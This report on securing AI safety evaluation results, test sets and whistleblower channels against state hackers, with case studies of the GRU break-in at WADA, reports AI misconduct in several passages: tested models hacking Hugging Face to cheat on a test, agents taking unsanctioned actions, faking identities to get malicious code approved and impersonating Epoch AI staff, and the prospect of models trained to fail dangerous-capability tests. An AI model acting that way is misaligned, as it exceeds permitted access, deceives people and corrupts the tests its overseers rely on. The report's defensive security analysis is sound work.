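# Protecting AI safety test results, test sets and whistleblower channels from state-linked hackers

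## What is protected, who holds it and who might want it

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can help cause serious harm, for example by guiding someone through making a chemical weapon or by breaking into a computer network. The companies that develop the most advanced models run these tests themselves, mostly before release. They also give access to outside evaluators, both private organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Irregular, and government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported in the summer of 2026 that most of this access is voluntary. The European Union requires providers of the general-purpose models that it classes as a systemic risk to carry out these evaluations.

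### One test, from question to finding

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of a test called Zero Energy. It wanted to know whether a model could "autonomously discover and exploit an attack path" through a company network where nobody had deliberately built one (AISI technical report, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). AISI needed a harder test because a model had already completed an earlier cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks) in April, though that network was small and weakly defended (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026).

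AISI spent five months on the new range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the set-up. SpecterOps, a US security company, helped build the network, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. The network imitates a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research, with separate systems of accounts and permissions for the corporate, management and research parts. Each run started on a machine with the usual attack tools, a network connection and no login. The model's only objective was to take administrative control of the research part, and it had to prove success by recovering the administrator's password hash, the scrambled form in which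 Windows stores a password. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards because it was measuring ability, not how well the refusals hold.

A hash is a short string, so marking an answer only requires comparing it with the correct one. AISI formats many of its tests this way, as "capture the flag" exercises in which a program checks whether the model found a hidden string. Tests of chemical or biological knowledge are more like exams. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes open-ended questions for which subject experts write marking rubrics. A second language model grades the answers, and staff calibrate its grades against those of human experts.

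Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the Zero Energy range in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra solved it in all 11 runs that it finished, with the twelfth cut short by an infrastructure fault, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The results have caveats, most of which AISI listed itself: the range had no human defenders, one important Windows protection was off for technical reasons, and a router error let the models reach internal services that they should have had to hack their way to.

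Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that solving a task proves that a model can do at least that much, while failing it proves little, because a better method may bring the ability out. In their best example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of the software flaws of one type in a benchmark. Other researchers then gave the same model new scaffolding, meaning software that supplies it with tools and structures its work, and it exploited 71 per cent at the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are therefore weak evidence that it is harmless. Scaffolding that lifts a model from 5 to 71 per cent is also worth stealing, even if every score is public, though Barnett and Thiergart do not make this point.

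### What a test leaves behind, and with whom

The published finding is a small part of the material that exists after a test. The table lists the rest and the organisations that would normally hold each item.

| Item | Contents | Usual holders |
|---|---|---|
| Questions or task environment | Prompts, simulated networks, laboratory scenarios | Evaluator; any contractor that helped to build it; the developer, if it logs what reaches its servers |
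| Answer key | Flags, model answers, marking rubrics | Evaluator; the experts who wrote it |
| Scoring code and scaffolding | Programs that run the model, equip it with tools and mark its work | Evaluator; partly public |
| Transcripts | Every prompt, command and reply | Evaluator; the developer, unless it has agreed not to log |
| Scores | Success rates, times, costs, comparisons with people and other models | Evaluator; developer; government institute |
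| Report | Findings, weaknesses, caveats | Evaluator; developer; sometimes a regulator; the public, often in a shorter version |

Four organisations were involved in Zero Energy before it became public: AISI, SpecterOps, the NCSC and OpenAI, whose models were being tested. Material also passes between holders afterwards. When models being tested at AISI went beyond their permitted targets in the summer of 2026, AISI told the developers, and OpenAI then published its own description of the task prompt. Developers may also see a lot without being told, because a model that runs on a company's servers receives the test questions there. AISI therefore asks companies to guarantee that they will not log its tests.

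Discussions of evaluation security rarely mention two other items, draft reports and risk models. AISI writes and reviews a draft report, including the headline claims it expects to make, before it receives the model. A thief could therefore learn which findings would alarm the institute before testing has produced any. AISI also keeps risk models, which trace how a given ability could lead to real harm. It says that detailed ones often need highly sensitive information about particular paths to harm and the people who might take them.

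### Three assets, and three kinds of damage

Most of the items in the table fall under two of the assets whose protection is at issue here. *Capability results* are everything that a test produces: scores, transcripts, methods and the weaknesses found. *Held-out test sets* are questions and answers that the evaluator keeps secret so that no developer can train a model on them. If they do end up in a model's training data, the effect is *contamination*, and the score becomes misleading. (Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, are a separate asset, for which the research organisation RAND has drawn up a five-level scale of protection.)

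The third asset is the *whistleblower channel*, which insiders can use to report wrongdoing, either internally or to an outside body. A company's compliance office, a hotline contractor, a regulator or a lawyer may hold the names, messages and attached documents the channel collects. This report covers it alongside test results and test sets because an employee may be the only person able to report that a company hid or rewrote a result.

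Security specialists classify damage to information by which of three properties it affects. *Confidentiality* means that only people entitled to read the information can read it, *integrity* means that nobody can change it unnoticed, and *availability* means that those who need it can get it in time. The examples below are invented.

| | Confidentiality lost | Integrity lost | Availability lost |
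|---|---|---|---|
| Capability results | A thief reads the transcript of a successful attack on a hardened network | An intruder lowers a score, so that a model seems to fall below a danger threshold | Ransomware locks the transcripts in the week when the developer must decide on release |
| Held-out test sets | A rival copies the questions and trains a model on them | Someone alters the answer key, and correct answers count as wrong | An attacker wipes a simulated network that took months to build |
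| Whistleblower channels | An intruder learns which employee reported a suppressed result | A forged report enters the channel and discredits the real ones | The reporting site goes down, and the employee gives up or uses ordinary email |

The columns overlap. Stealing a test set immediately breaches confidentiality, and it also damages the integrity of later results from that set, even if nobody alters a results file.

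### What a state might want

A state-linked actor is a hacking group that works for a government or with its support. The most obvious reason for such a group to target an evaluator is to learn early how capable a rival's models are. Evaluation data can reveal both a developer's present capabilities and the direction of its work, according to *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study from the Royal United Services Institute in London. Even knowing that a test exists can be informative. AISI gives a code name to each main AI company and another to each pre-release test.

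State-linked hackers might also want details of unrepaired weaknesses. A test report may describe ways around a model's safeguards that the developer hasn't yet fixed, and the test itself may contain flaws in ordinary software. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a cybersecurity benchmark, built on serious unpublished vulnerabilities. He said that to do this responsibly, he would have to buy them for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Ten such tasks would put $500,000 to $1 million worth of vulnerabilities on one evaluator's server, and by Canal's account, the governments likely to steal them are already buying vulnerabilities of this kind.

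A stolen recipe for harm stays useful even after the developer has repaired its model. It might be a transcript in which a model without safeguards solves a step in making a weapon, or breaks a defence that many real companies use. How much a state would gain is less clear. Barnett and Thiergart observe that sophisticated actors may find it easier to pursue their aims directly than to extract help from an AI system, as long as the system does not much exceed human ability. A government with a mature weapons programme would probably learn little from such a transcript, but a government without one could learn more, as could an armed group that a government gave it to.

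States may also care about tests of their own country's models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation is responsible for examining adversaries' AI systems for security flaws and hidden malicious behaviour, so a government whose companies' systems are examined has a reason to want the questions in advance. Cheating on an ordinary benchmark means training the model on the answers to raise its score, but someone cheating on a dangerous-capability test would want a low score and could train the model to fail or refuse exactly those questions while keeping the underlying ability. AISI has named the manipulation of systems to fail specific tasks as a concern for the future.

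Once an unwelcome finding is public, an attacker can only try to discredit the tester. Any evaluator's files contain disagreements, abandoned drafts and mistakes. AISI itself disclosed the router error in Zero Energy. If it had kept quiet, a leaked email about the error could have damaged the institute's credibility more than the error damaged the result, and a forger could have mixed invented emails in with the real one.

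Finally, a government may want to identify a source. It may want to know who inside a national AI company is talking to foreign regulators or journalists, or which employee of a foreign company has a grievance that a recruiter could use. A single name is enough for either purpose, and the thief does not need to understand the technical material.

### What the public record shows

As of December 2026, there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing or altering AI evaluation results. The closest incidents were not carried out by states. In July 2026, an intruder broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models and testing resources. OpenAI later established that the intruder was a combination of its own models, which it had been testing with reduced safeguards. Fortune (2026), drawing on OpenAI's account, reported that the models did it to cheat on the test.

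In the AISI tests mentioned above, agents running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and one agent created fake online identities to get a person to approve malicious code, according to The Standard's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches*. AISI found no real-world harm. Then in October, agents in another outside evaluation probed the website of Epoch AI, a research group that builds benchmarks, and impersonated staff. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* states that they reached no private data.

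The Hugging Face case suggests that the infrastructure around AI testing can be penetrated. A set of models managed it while trying to pass a test, so a well-funded intelligence service probably could too. However, none of this is evidence about states.

The lack of a confirmed state case is weak evidence that none has happened. Hurel and colleagues point out that disclosure of incidents involving frontier models is limited and that no comprehensive framework exists for reporting them. Copying a file also leaves the original in place, so the owner may never notice the theft. Owners who do notice have reasons to keep quiet. A former METR researcher told Axios that an evaluator that depends on voluntary access has to stay on good terms with the developers. Admitting to a breach would make that harder. A government institute may not want the thief to know what it has detected.

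The absence of any known case is some evidence that nobody has tried to discredit a tester, since such an attempt has to be public to work. It reveals almost nothing about espionage, which works best when nobody hears of it. Barnett and Thiergart cite expert opinion that determined states could steal model weights, and a suggestion that this may already have happened. That opinion dates from 2024 and concerns a different asset, but test results travel as ordinary documents through more hands than weights do, which is unlikely to make them harder to steal.

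### How anti-doping testing works

Little is on record about attacks on AI testing, so most of the evidence has to come from other bodies whose tests governments have wanted to read or discredit. The closest parallel is in sport. An anti-doping organisation sends an officer to collect urine or blood from an athlete. The athlete seals the sample in two bottles, A and B, marked with a code number but no name. A laboratory accredited by the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA) analyses the A bottle and stores the B bottle. If it finds a banned substance, it reports the code number to the organisation that ordered the test, which matches the number to the athlete. The organisation then checks for a medical exemption, permission to use an otherwise banned drug for a diagnosed condition. An athlete whose exemption covers the finding has normally broken no rule. Any other athlete can ask the laboratory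 to analyse the B bottle, and if the second analysis does not confirm the first, the finding is dropped. WADA's database, ADAMS, holds test results, medical exemptions and the whereabouts that top athletes must file so that officers can find them without warning. State-linked hackers broke into ADAMS in 2016 and published athletes' medical exemptions.

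## Deciding how much protection each item needs

Strong protection costs money and slows down colleagues as well as thieves, so someone has to decide which items deserve it. If an anti-doping organisation guarded an athlete's medical exemption as closely as a weapons laboratory guards its designs, the record would be hard to use, because whoever handles a positive test needs to see it within days and may work for a different organisation. AI evaluators have the same difficulty with transcripts and reports.

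### Four questions for each item

US federal agencies have graded their information since 2004 under a standard called FIPS 199. For each type of information, an agency separately rates the harm from a loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability as low, moderate or high. A published safety notice needs no confidentiality but may need high integrity, which a single label such as "public" would hide.

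A procedure for test material can keep the same separation and add the matter of time. It asks four questions:

1. How much harm could someone do by reading the item? The grade is low if the owner would lose face or a small advantage. It is medium if particular people would suffer or a test would stop working, and high if the reader could use the item to injure people or break into systems that many depend on.
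2. How much harm would follow if someone altered it unnoticed? The grade is low if nobody relies on the item for a decision. It is medium if the change could cause a wrong decision about one person, or weaken the evidence for a larger decision. It is high if the change could cause a wrong decision about releasing a model, or spoil the results of every model that takes the test.
3. Can the owner repair the loss? A backup repairs an altered file, but nothing makes a thief forget what he has read.
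4. How long does secrecy matter? The best answer names an event, such as publication or the repair of a software flaw, because staff then know when they can relax.

There is no separate question about availability because a second copy kept elsewhere can usually replace a lost file. That copy needs the same protection as the original, and it gives a thief another target.

Few people and few machines should hold an item that would do great harm if attackers read it. If altering an item would do great harm, staff need an independent record to compare it with, even if the item is not secret. Where the owner could not repair a loss, it makes sense to raise the item's grade by one step, because all the money then has to go into prevention.

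The question about time has become harder to answer because encryption may not last as long as some secrets need to. Daily Sabah reported that in early December 2026 the US National Security Agency said unspecified discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption, though the agency and other US officials added that the risk was not immediate and widespread. Gupta reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* that the agency also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information in the hope of reading it later. An encrypted file copied by a thief today may therefore become readable at an unknown date, which matters a good deal for a medical record or a method of making a poison, but hardly at all for a score that will be public in three weeks.

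### Four items, graded

The table applies the questions to one item from sport and three from AI testing. The grades are judgements, and an organisation with different material could reasonably choose different grades.

| Item | Harm if read | Harm if altered | Can the owner repair the loss? | How long secrecy matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete's medical exemption | Medium | Medium | Not once someone has read it; an altered record, yes | The athlete's lifetime |
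| Headline score | Low | High | Yes, until someone acts on a false one | Until publication |
| Transcript showing a working route to harm | High | Medium | Only if someone can close the route | Until then, which may mean decades |
| Held-out answer key | Medium | High | Yes, but new questions may take months | As long as the test is in use |

The grade for reading goes up from medium to high because an athlete can never make a leaked diagnosis private again, even though nobody can build a weapon with a medical exemption. Alteration could also do harm, because an intruder could delete a genuine exemption and expose an innocent athlete to a doping charge, or forge one and protect a cheat. A false entry is easier to correct than a leak, since the doctor who treated the athlete and the body that granted the exemption should both have their own records.

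Nearly all the risk to a headline score comes from alteration. A spy who saw GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 out of 12 on Zero Energy a week before AISI published it would have gained only a week's advance notice. If an intruder had changed it to 2 out of 12 before anyone acted on it, the developer might have released the model with weaker safeguards than it needed. An inflated score could delay a harmless model for months, which would benefit a rival. AISI could find the error by marking the transcripts again or repeating the test. At the median cost of $168 a run, 12 new runs would cost about $2,000, plus staff time. But if the developer had already published the model's weights, it could not withdraw them after learning the correct score.

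Transcripts vary in sensitivity more than any other item, and the grade in the table is for the most sensitive ones. A transcript in which a model fails to open a file is worthless to an attacker. One that records a successful attack on a common defence is dangerous until companies have repaired the defence. One that contains a workable chemical route stays dangerous indefinitely, because no repair can stop the route from working.

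rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a personal site that covers security, contains a real case of a secret with an end date. A METR employee spent three weeks in February and March attacking the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its own staff's use of AI, and found several new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has since patched some of them. The company also knows of simple ways to disable the monitoring, and it describes these only in the unredacted version of its report, to keep them out of search indexes and training data. The mention of training data is a reminder that the unwanted reader may be a model.

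A transcript also loses value when thieves can make their own. One writer, at rud.is, believes that GLM 5.3, whose weights anyone can download, is as capable as Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation only. If that is true for a particular task, a thief could run GLM 5.3 and get much the same transcript without stealing it. Whenever a strong open model appears, an evaluator should recheck the items it graded as needing high protection.

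The answer key gets only a medium grade for reading, because a list of answers injures nobody directly. A leak can lead to contamination, and then the evaluator needs a new test. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, which gives an idea of how long that can take. An altered key is worse in one way, because it falsifies the result of every model that takes the test until someone notices. But it is easy to fix, because staff can restore the key from a copy and mark the stored answers again.

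The score and the transcript have nearly opposite grades, yet they usually appear in the same report. A document has to take the highest grade of anything inside it, so one paragraph from a dangerous transcript can make a 40-page report too sensitive to send to the people who need the score. Moving that paragraph to a separate annex solves most of the problem. Harmless items can also become sensitive when combined. Ten scores that each reveal little might together show which defences a model beats and which still stop it.

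### The stakes in sport and in AI

If hackers publish an athlete's medical record, the athlete loses privacy and the anti-doping organisation loses some of its standing, but the harm goes no further. Someone who reads an AI transcript may learn how to hurt people who have no connection with the test. Altered results can also affect more people in AI than in sport. A false doping result can end an athlete's career or give a medal to a cheat, and the Moscow laboratory's data has already been manipulated. A false AI result could lead a developer to release a model to millions of users or withhold it from them.

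A leaked medical record almost certainly harms a known person, but a leaked dangerous transcript causes harm only if the thief wants to use the method, can carry it out and had no easier one. The comparison therefore doesn't show that AI evaluators need stronger protection than anti-doping organisations for everything they hold. Most stolen transcripts would probably cause no harm. The case for guarding them rests on how bad the rare exception could be, and nobody has good figures for how rare it is.

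Test results are also easier to repair in AI than in sport, at least while the tested model still exists. A laboratory has a limited amount of an athlete's urine and can't collect more from the day of the race, whereas an evaluator can rerun the same model as often as it can pay for. This depends on the developer, which has to keep the exact version, provide it again, and switch off the safeguards again if they were off the first time.

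Leaks of AI safety test records could also harm people's privacy, as leaks in sport have. Hurel and colleagues list "human uplift" evaluations, which study how far a model could help malicious people with harmful tasks, among the tests that outside evaluators carry out. If such a study uses volunteers, the evaluator may hold records of named people attempting steps towards a weapon. Those people would have good reason to fear a leak, so the records are more like athletes' medical exemptions than test scores.

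### How RUSI rates the same material

In a May 2026 study for RUSI, Hurel and colleagues rate this kind of material in what they call the Access–Risk Matrix. It grew out of three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts in total. The rows are kinds of access an outside evaluator might have to a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private), and the columns are ways that access could lead to harm. A "high" rating means that the access is a main route to the harm, which would be much harder to cause without it. "Medium" means that the access helps noticeably, and "low" means that its contribution is indirect or limited.

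The row for evaluation data and results reads as follows.

| Risk | Rating | Reason in the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental exposure | High | Sensitive findings and methods get out |
| Capability reconstruction (learning enough to build a similar model) | Medium | Results reveal what the model can do and where development is heading |
| Bypassing the model's safeguards | Medium | Results reveal known vulnerabilities and defences |
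| Credential compromise | Medium | Attackers obtain logins to the evaluation systems |
| Manipulation of the model | Low | Same reason as for capability reconstruction |
| Weaponisation | Low | Threat models could help an attacker choose targets |
| Model theft; access that outlasts its purpose | Not applicable | None |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that evaluation data, evaluation results and ordinary querying of a model carry the lowest risk overall. That fits poorly with the high grades given above to transcripts and scores.

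Part of the difference comes from averaging. One row covers everything from a benchmark percentage to a recorded break-in, and if most of it is harmless, a low overall rating is fair. The definition of weaponisation matters more. In the RUSI study, weaponisation means that an adversary applies the model's capabilities to cause real harm. Someone who steals a transcript of a working attack doesn't need the model, so the column does not clearly cover that case. A "low" rating is reasonable for a table of scores but too low for the worst transcripts.

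The matrix has a larger gap for the headline score, because no column rates the risk of altered results. It covers manipulation only of the model itself, for example by poisoning its training data, so it leaves out an intruder who changes the score without touching the model. The matrix suits the answer key somewhat better. The "high" rating for accidental exposure fits a secret that one careless upload can destroy, but the row does not include the fact that the test would stop working afterwards. The row also leaves out records about people, which would be the nearest thing to a medical exemption.

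The matrix has these gaps because it covers what outside access could do to a developer's model, not what the public loses when a result is false. A developer such as Google, which supported the project, would naturally want this focus. However, evaluators also took part in the workshops, and the published method contains no sign that Google influenced individual ratings. The study covers only evaluation companies and independent researchers and excludes government regulators, so its ratings may not fit a state body such as AISI.

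Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and open to reclassification, and they cite training and evaluation data as an example of how subjective such ratings are. They also warn that even less sensitive evaluation data can help attackers carry out further attacks. An evaluator could sensibly adopt their "high" rating for accidental exposure, but it should grade its transcripts and scores separately.

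### The attackers behind RAND's five levels

After grading an item for harm, an organisation still has to decide which attackers to keep out. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, sorts attacks on model weights into five classes by the people, time and money behind them, and defines a security level (SL) for each. A developer at SL3 can probably stop attacks in the first three classes.

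| Level | Attack it should stop | Rough resources of the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One capable person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professional but opportunistic attacks | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies and their like | About 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, with state support |
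| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | About 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The gap between SL3 and SL4 matters most for state-linked actors. Attackers in the fourth class have more staff than those in the third, and they have a government that can intercept communications and protect them from prosecution. SL4 is meant to stop a state's everyday operations, and SL5 is meant to stop the ones it cares about most. A state might assign its everyday hackers to an evaluator's mailbox and reserve its best people for stealing model weights.

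These attacker classes are just as useful for documents if an organisation considers them separately from the grade for harm. State-linked hackers stole athletes' medical exemptions, which have no military use, because publishing them embarrassed people. A rival company might want an answer key more than any government does, but it would probably not go as far as an intelligence service to get it. The likely thieves of a dangerous transcript include governments that already buy software vulnerabilities. The exemptions and the transcript therefore both need defences against states, although only the transcript could contribute to deaths.

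Few evaluators could stop an attacker of the fourth class, who may spend $10 million on one operation. An organisation that can't defend an item against the people likely to want it can still hold less of that item. It might keep the dangerous steps on a machine with no network connection, leave them with the developer, or delete them once someone has checked the result.

### Where the developers stand

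Even the large developers appear to fall short of SL4. On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. According to Daily Sabah, the newspaper relied on two people familiar with the matter, and Reuters could not verify the report. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied the companies' security, told the Financial Times on the record that the two companies were "not even fully at Rand SL-3", Gupta reports.

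According to rud.is, an appendix to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) says the company designed its current protections against cybercriminals, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. They are not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or state attackers who combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic adds that no leading developer yet meets the higher standard that would cover these attackers. This fits a company at about SL3 and makes the Financial Times' report more believable, though the newspaper's sources may have been drawing on the same document.

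Rosen said better protection would require isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and giving fewer employees access, all of which could slow the development of models. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Anthropic replied that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights and that the problem needed cooperation between companies and governments.

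The ratings cover model weights, which developers have the strongest commercial reason to protect, but not evaluation reports or outside evaluators.

Attempts to steal this other material may also increase. Anthropic expects theft of weights to become more attractive as it closes the easier routes to its models' abilities, for example by checking customers more strictly. By the same reasoning, transcripts of somebody else using a powerful model without safeguards become more valuable as it gets harder to use one that way.

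### Why defences for weights do not protect reports

Developers can make a large weights file slow to steal by limiting egress bandwidth, the speed at which data can leave a network. Anthropic's list of ten security controls, as given by rud.is, includes such limits. At 10 megabits per second, a 1-terabyte file (8 trillion bits) takes 800,000 seconds to leave, or a little over nine days, which gives the security team a fair chance to notice.

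| Item | Illustrative size | Time to leave at 10 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | 1 TB | About 9 days |
| Transcripts from a whole test | 1 GB | About 13 minutes |
| Evaluation report | 5 MB | 4 seconds |
| Answers to 1,000 multiple-choice questions | 250 bytes | Less than a thousandth of a second |

A tighter limit would not help. For stealing the weights to take a full year, a company would have to cut the connection to about a quarter of a megabit per second. At that speed, a thief could still copy the report in under three minutes, and the evaluator's own staff could hardly work. The answer to Zero Energy is even smaller. It is a password hash, which in current versions of Windows is usually 32 characters long, so a thief could write it down by hand.

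Reports differ from model weights in more than size. One page of a report may contain the whole finding, whereas part of a weights file is worth little. Nobody needs to read the weights, so a developer can run its model inside a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner can't read, and still sell the output. But people have to open a report, discuss it and often send it to another organisation, and anyone who has read it can repeat the main point from memory.

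Several of the ten controls still work for documents. Hardware security keys (small devices that staff plug in to prove who they are) protect any account, and so does a rule that only approved devices may connect. Dividing a network into separate parts can keep a hacker who breaks into the press office's systems from reaching the transcripts. Anthropic also requires two people to approve access to weights. That would suit an answer key, which few people need to open, but would be impractical for a draft that six colleagues edit every day. Monitoring for unusual activity is a weaker defence here, because a hacker who uses a stolen login to open one report looks much like an employee at work.

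An incident in April 2026 showed that a serious breach can happen without anyone touching the weights. Contractors at firms that label data for Anthropic exploited a flaw in a data-collection platform and obtained an API key, a code that lets a program use a model. According to rud.is, the key worked for about two weeks and gave access to several models, including Mythos Preview. Anthropic shut it off within 90 minutes of finding out. A defence that watched only for a nine-day transfer of the weights would not have detected the breach.

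### What the law requires

The law has concentrated on weights too. The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to give adequate cybersecurity protection to the model and its physical infrastructure, but that requirement does not mention evaluation results. One of the Act's recitals, which explain the law but are not binding by themselves, mentions the security of weights, algorithms, servers and "data sets". A lawyer could argue that "data sets" includes test sets, but the term more naturally refers to training data.

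The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, follows the same pattern. Its security commitment covers models and their infrastructure, with detailed measures for unreleased weights. Some of its general measures, such as network access control, would also protect reports on the same network, but only as a side effect. The Code also increases the amount of sensitive material that outsiders hold. According to Hurel and colleagues, signatories promise to give independent evaluators sufficient access, information, time and resources, including access to model versions without safeguards where appropriate.

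California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer. The law has no matching requirement for scores, transcripts or answer keys.

The EU AI Act requires the authorities that apply it to keep the information they obtain confidential, protect it with adequate cybersecurity measures and delete it when they no longer need it. A developer's evaluation report may therefore have firmer legal protection in a regulator's files than in the developer's own.

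Existing rules protect an athlete's medical exemption better than any of the AI items. EU data protection law treats health information as a special category and requires every organisation that handles it to secure it appropriately. WADA also has a privacy standard for anti-doping organisations. Trade-secret law gives AI companies a reason to protect their results, since a company that takes no reasonable steps to keep a secret may lose the right to sue over its theft. But this law protects the owner's commercial interest, and the owner can choose to give up that protection.

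Private evaluators are therefore bound mainly by their agreements with the developer. Hurel and colleagues recommend including security terms in these agreements, among them a duty to destroy data. This is sensible for a dangerous transcript, because nobody can steal a deleted file. But grading also reveals a drawback. Once the evaluator has deleted the transcripts, it cannot re-mark them if someone disputes the score, and the developer may be left with the only full record of a test of its own model.

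## Securing accounts, partner organisations and travelling staff

A requirement to delete transcripts does not protect them from a thief who logs in before the deadline. In the best-documented attacks on testing bodies, the thieves mostly used valid logins, often those of people who worked for a partner organisation or were travelling for work.

### The break-in at ADAMS

There are two detailed accounts of the 2016 break-in at WADA's database. WADA issued the first within a month of the leak, while its investigators were still at work, and it is available as the International Paralympic Committee's *WADA updates on cyber security breach* (2016). The second is the indictment from 4 October 2018, when the US Justice Department charged seven officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. *U.S. charges 7 Russian intel officers for cybercrimes* (Katz, Satter and Cook, 2018) reported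 that the charges came hours after Western officials had made new accusations against the GRU. The indictment, *United States of America v. Aleksei Sergeyevich Morenets* (US District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania), describes the hackers' actions almost day by day, but its contents are accusations, and the seven men are legally presumed innocent.

In June 2016 WADA created a separate area of ADAMS for the Rio Olympics and gave the International Olympic Committee (IOC) full administrative control of it. The IOC issued logins to the people running the doping tests, including two to WADA's observers.

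On 18 July an investigator appointed by WADA reported that the Russian state had subverted doping tests, and WADA recommended keeping Russia's team out of the Games. Somebody began scanning WADA's network for weak points the same day. On 2 August, according to the indictment, a GRU officer named Ivan Yermakov looked up how ADAMS users recover a forgotten password. Over the next week he and his colleagues registered web domains that imitated WADA's. One used "rn" in place of an "m", which is hard to spot in many typefaces.

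On 4 August eleven WADA employees received a spear-phishing email that appeared to come from the agency's chief technology officer and asked them to confirm their accounts. About four clicked, and the hackers got their logins. The next day Yermakov studied one employee's LinkedIn profile. Within minutes the group had made a link for that person, who clicked on it too. On 9 August a fake IT manager told staff to update Cisco software, and at least one typed in a username and password.

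None of this seems to have given the hackers access to the medical records. According to the US Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers with International Hacking*, they had probably either failed to get the necessary logins or got logins without permission to see the files. So two GRU officers flew to Rio on 13 August to break into the Wi-Fi networks that anti-doping officials were using, while Yermakov researched the routers in the officials' hotels. On 19 August, about 15 hours before the two men left, an IOC anti-doping official logged in to ADAMS as an administrator, and the hackers captured the username and password. They also obtained the same official's second login, which was for the Games.

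The intruders entered the Rio area repeatedly between 25 August and 12 September and exported data in bulk on 29 August and 6 September. An invented activist group, the Fancy Bears' Hack Team, began publishing records on its website on 12 September according to the prosecutors, or 13 September according to WADA. It eventually published records of nearly 250 athletes from almost 30 countries, and some of the records had been altered.

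WADA suspected that the official lost the password to the spear phishing, which had also targeted IOC email accounts, while the US Department of Justice attributes the theft to the Wi-Fi operation. The prosecutors' version is probably the better one because they had two more years and some captured equipment to work with, but they do not explain how controlling a Wi-Fi network gave the hackers a password that the website should have encrypted in transit. The hackers might have used the network to send the official to a fake login page, in which case both versions are partly right. Either way, a username and password appear to have been enough to get in.

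The hackers got into a partner's account with wide reading rights. It showed the exemption history of athletes who competed in Rio, and the hackers published expired exemptions as well as current ones. An official deciding whether a drug found in August 2016 was allowed would rarely need an exemption that ran out years earlier. The hackers did not get into the rest of ADAMS, which held the whereabouts of nearly 30,000 athletes. WADA had separated the Games data from the rest of the system but had put few restrictions on access within the Games data.

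### Hotel Wi-Fi in Rio and Lausanne

An official of the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) was also in Rio that summer and used hotel Wi-Fi to work on the agency's systems. According to the indictment, on 6 September the hackers obtained the official's logins for email and for the agency's VPN, an encrypted connection that lets staff reach the office network remotely. The mailbox held more than 90,000 messages, including summaries of athletes' test results and prescribed medicines. Over the following week the hackers tried the same logins on 33 other USADA systems and failed every time, but the official's email already contained much of what they wanted.

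In mid-September WADA hosted an anti-doping conference in Lausanne, Switzerland. Two GRU officers arrived on 18 September and checked into hotels where delegates were staying. The next day the Canadian Centre for Ethics in Sport (CCES), Canada's anti-doping agency, publicly condemned the attack on ADAMS. Prosecutors allege that the two men broke into a hotel's Wi-Fi that same day and used it to reach the laptop of a senior CCES official.

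The official found out by chance on 20 September, after noticing a message in the "sent" folder that somebody else had written. It was addressed to the chief medical officer of another sports body and had a link that looked malicious and a garbled phone signature, "Sent from my SamsunCopenhagen". Meanwhile, the hackers had used the official's login to move from the laptop into the CCES network in Canada. They kept their access until at least 24 October, when the agency took the network offline, nearly five weeks after the official found the email.

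### The attempt in The Hague

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sends inspectors to investigate suspected chemical attacks. In April 2018 it was dealing with chemical weapons use in Syria and the poisoning of a former GRU officer in England. Four GRU officers landed in the Netherlands on 10 April with diplomatic passports, and someone from the Russian embassy escorted them through customs. They checked into a hotel next to the OPCW's headquarters and hid Wi-Fi interception equipment in the boot of a rental car. On 13 April they parked beside the OPCW's grounds with the boot facing the building and a jacket over the antenna.

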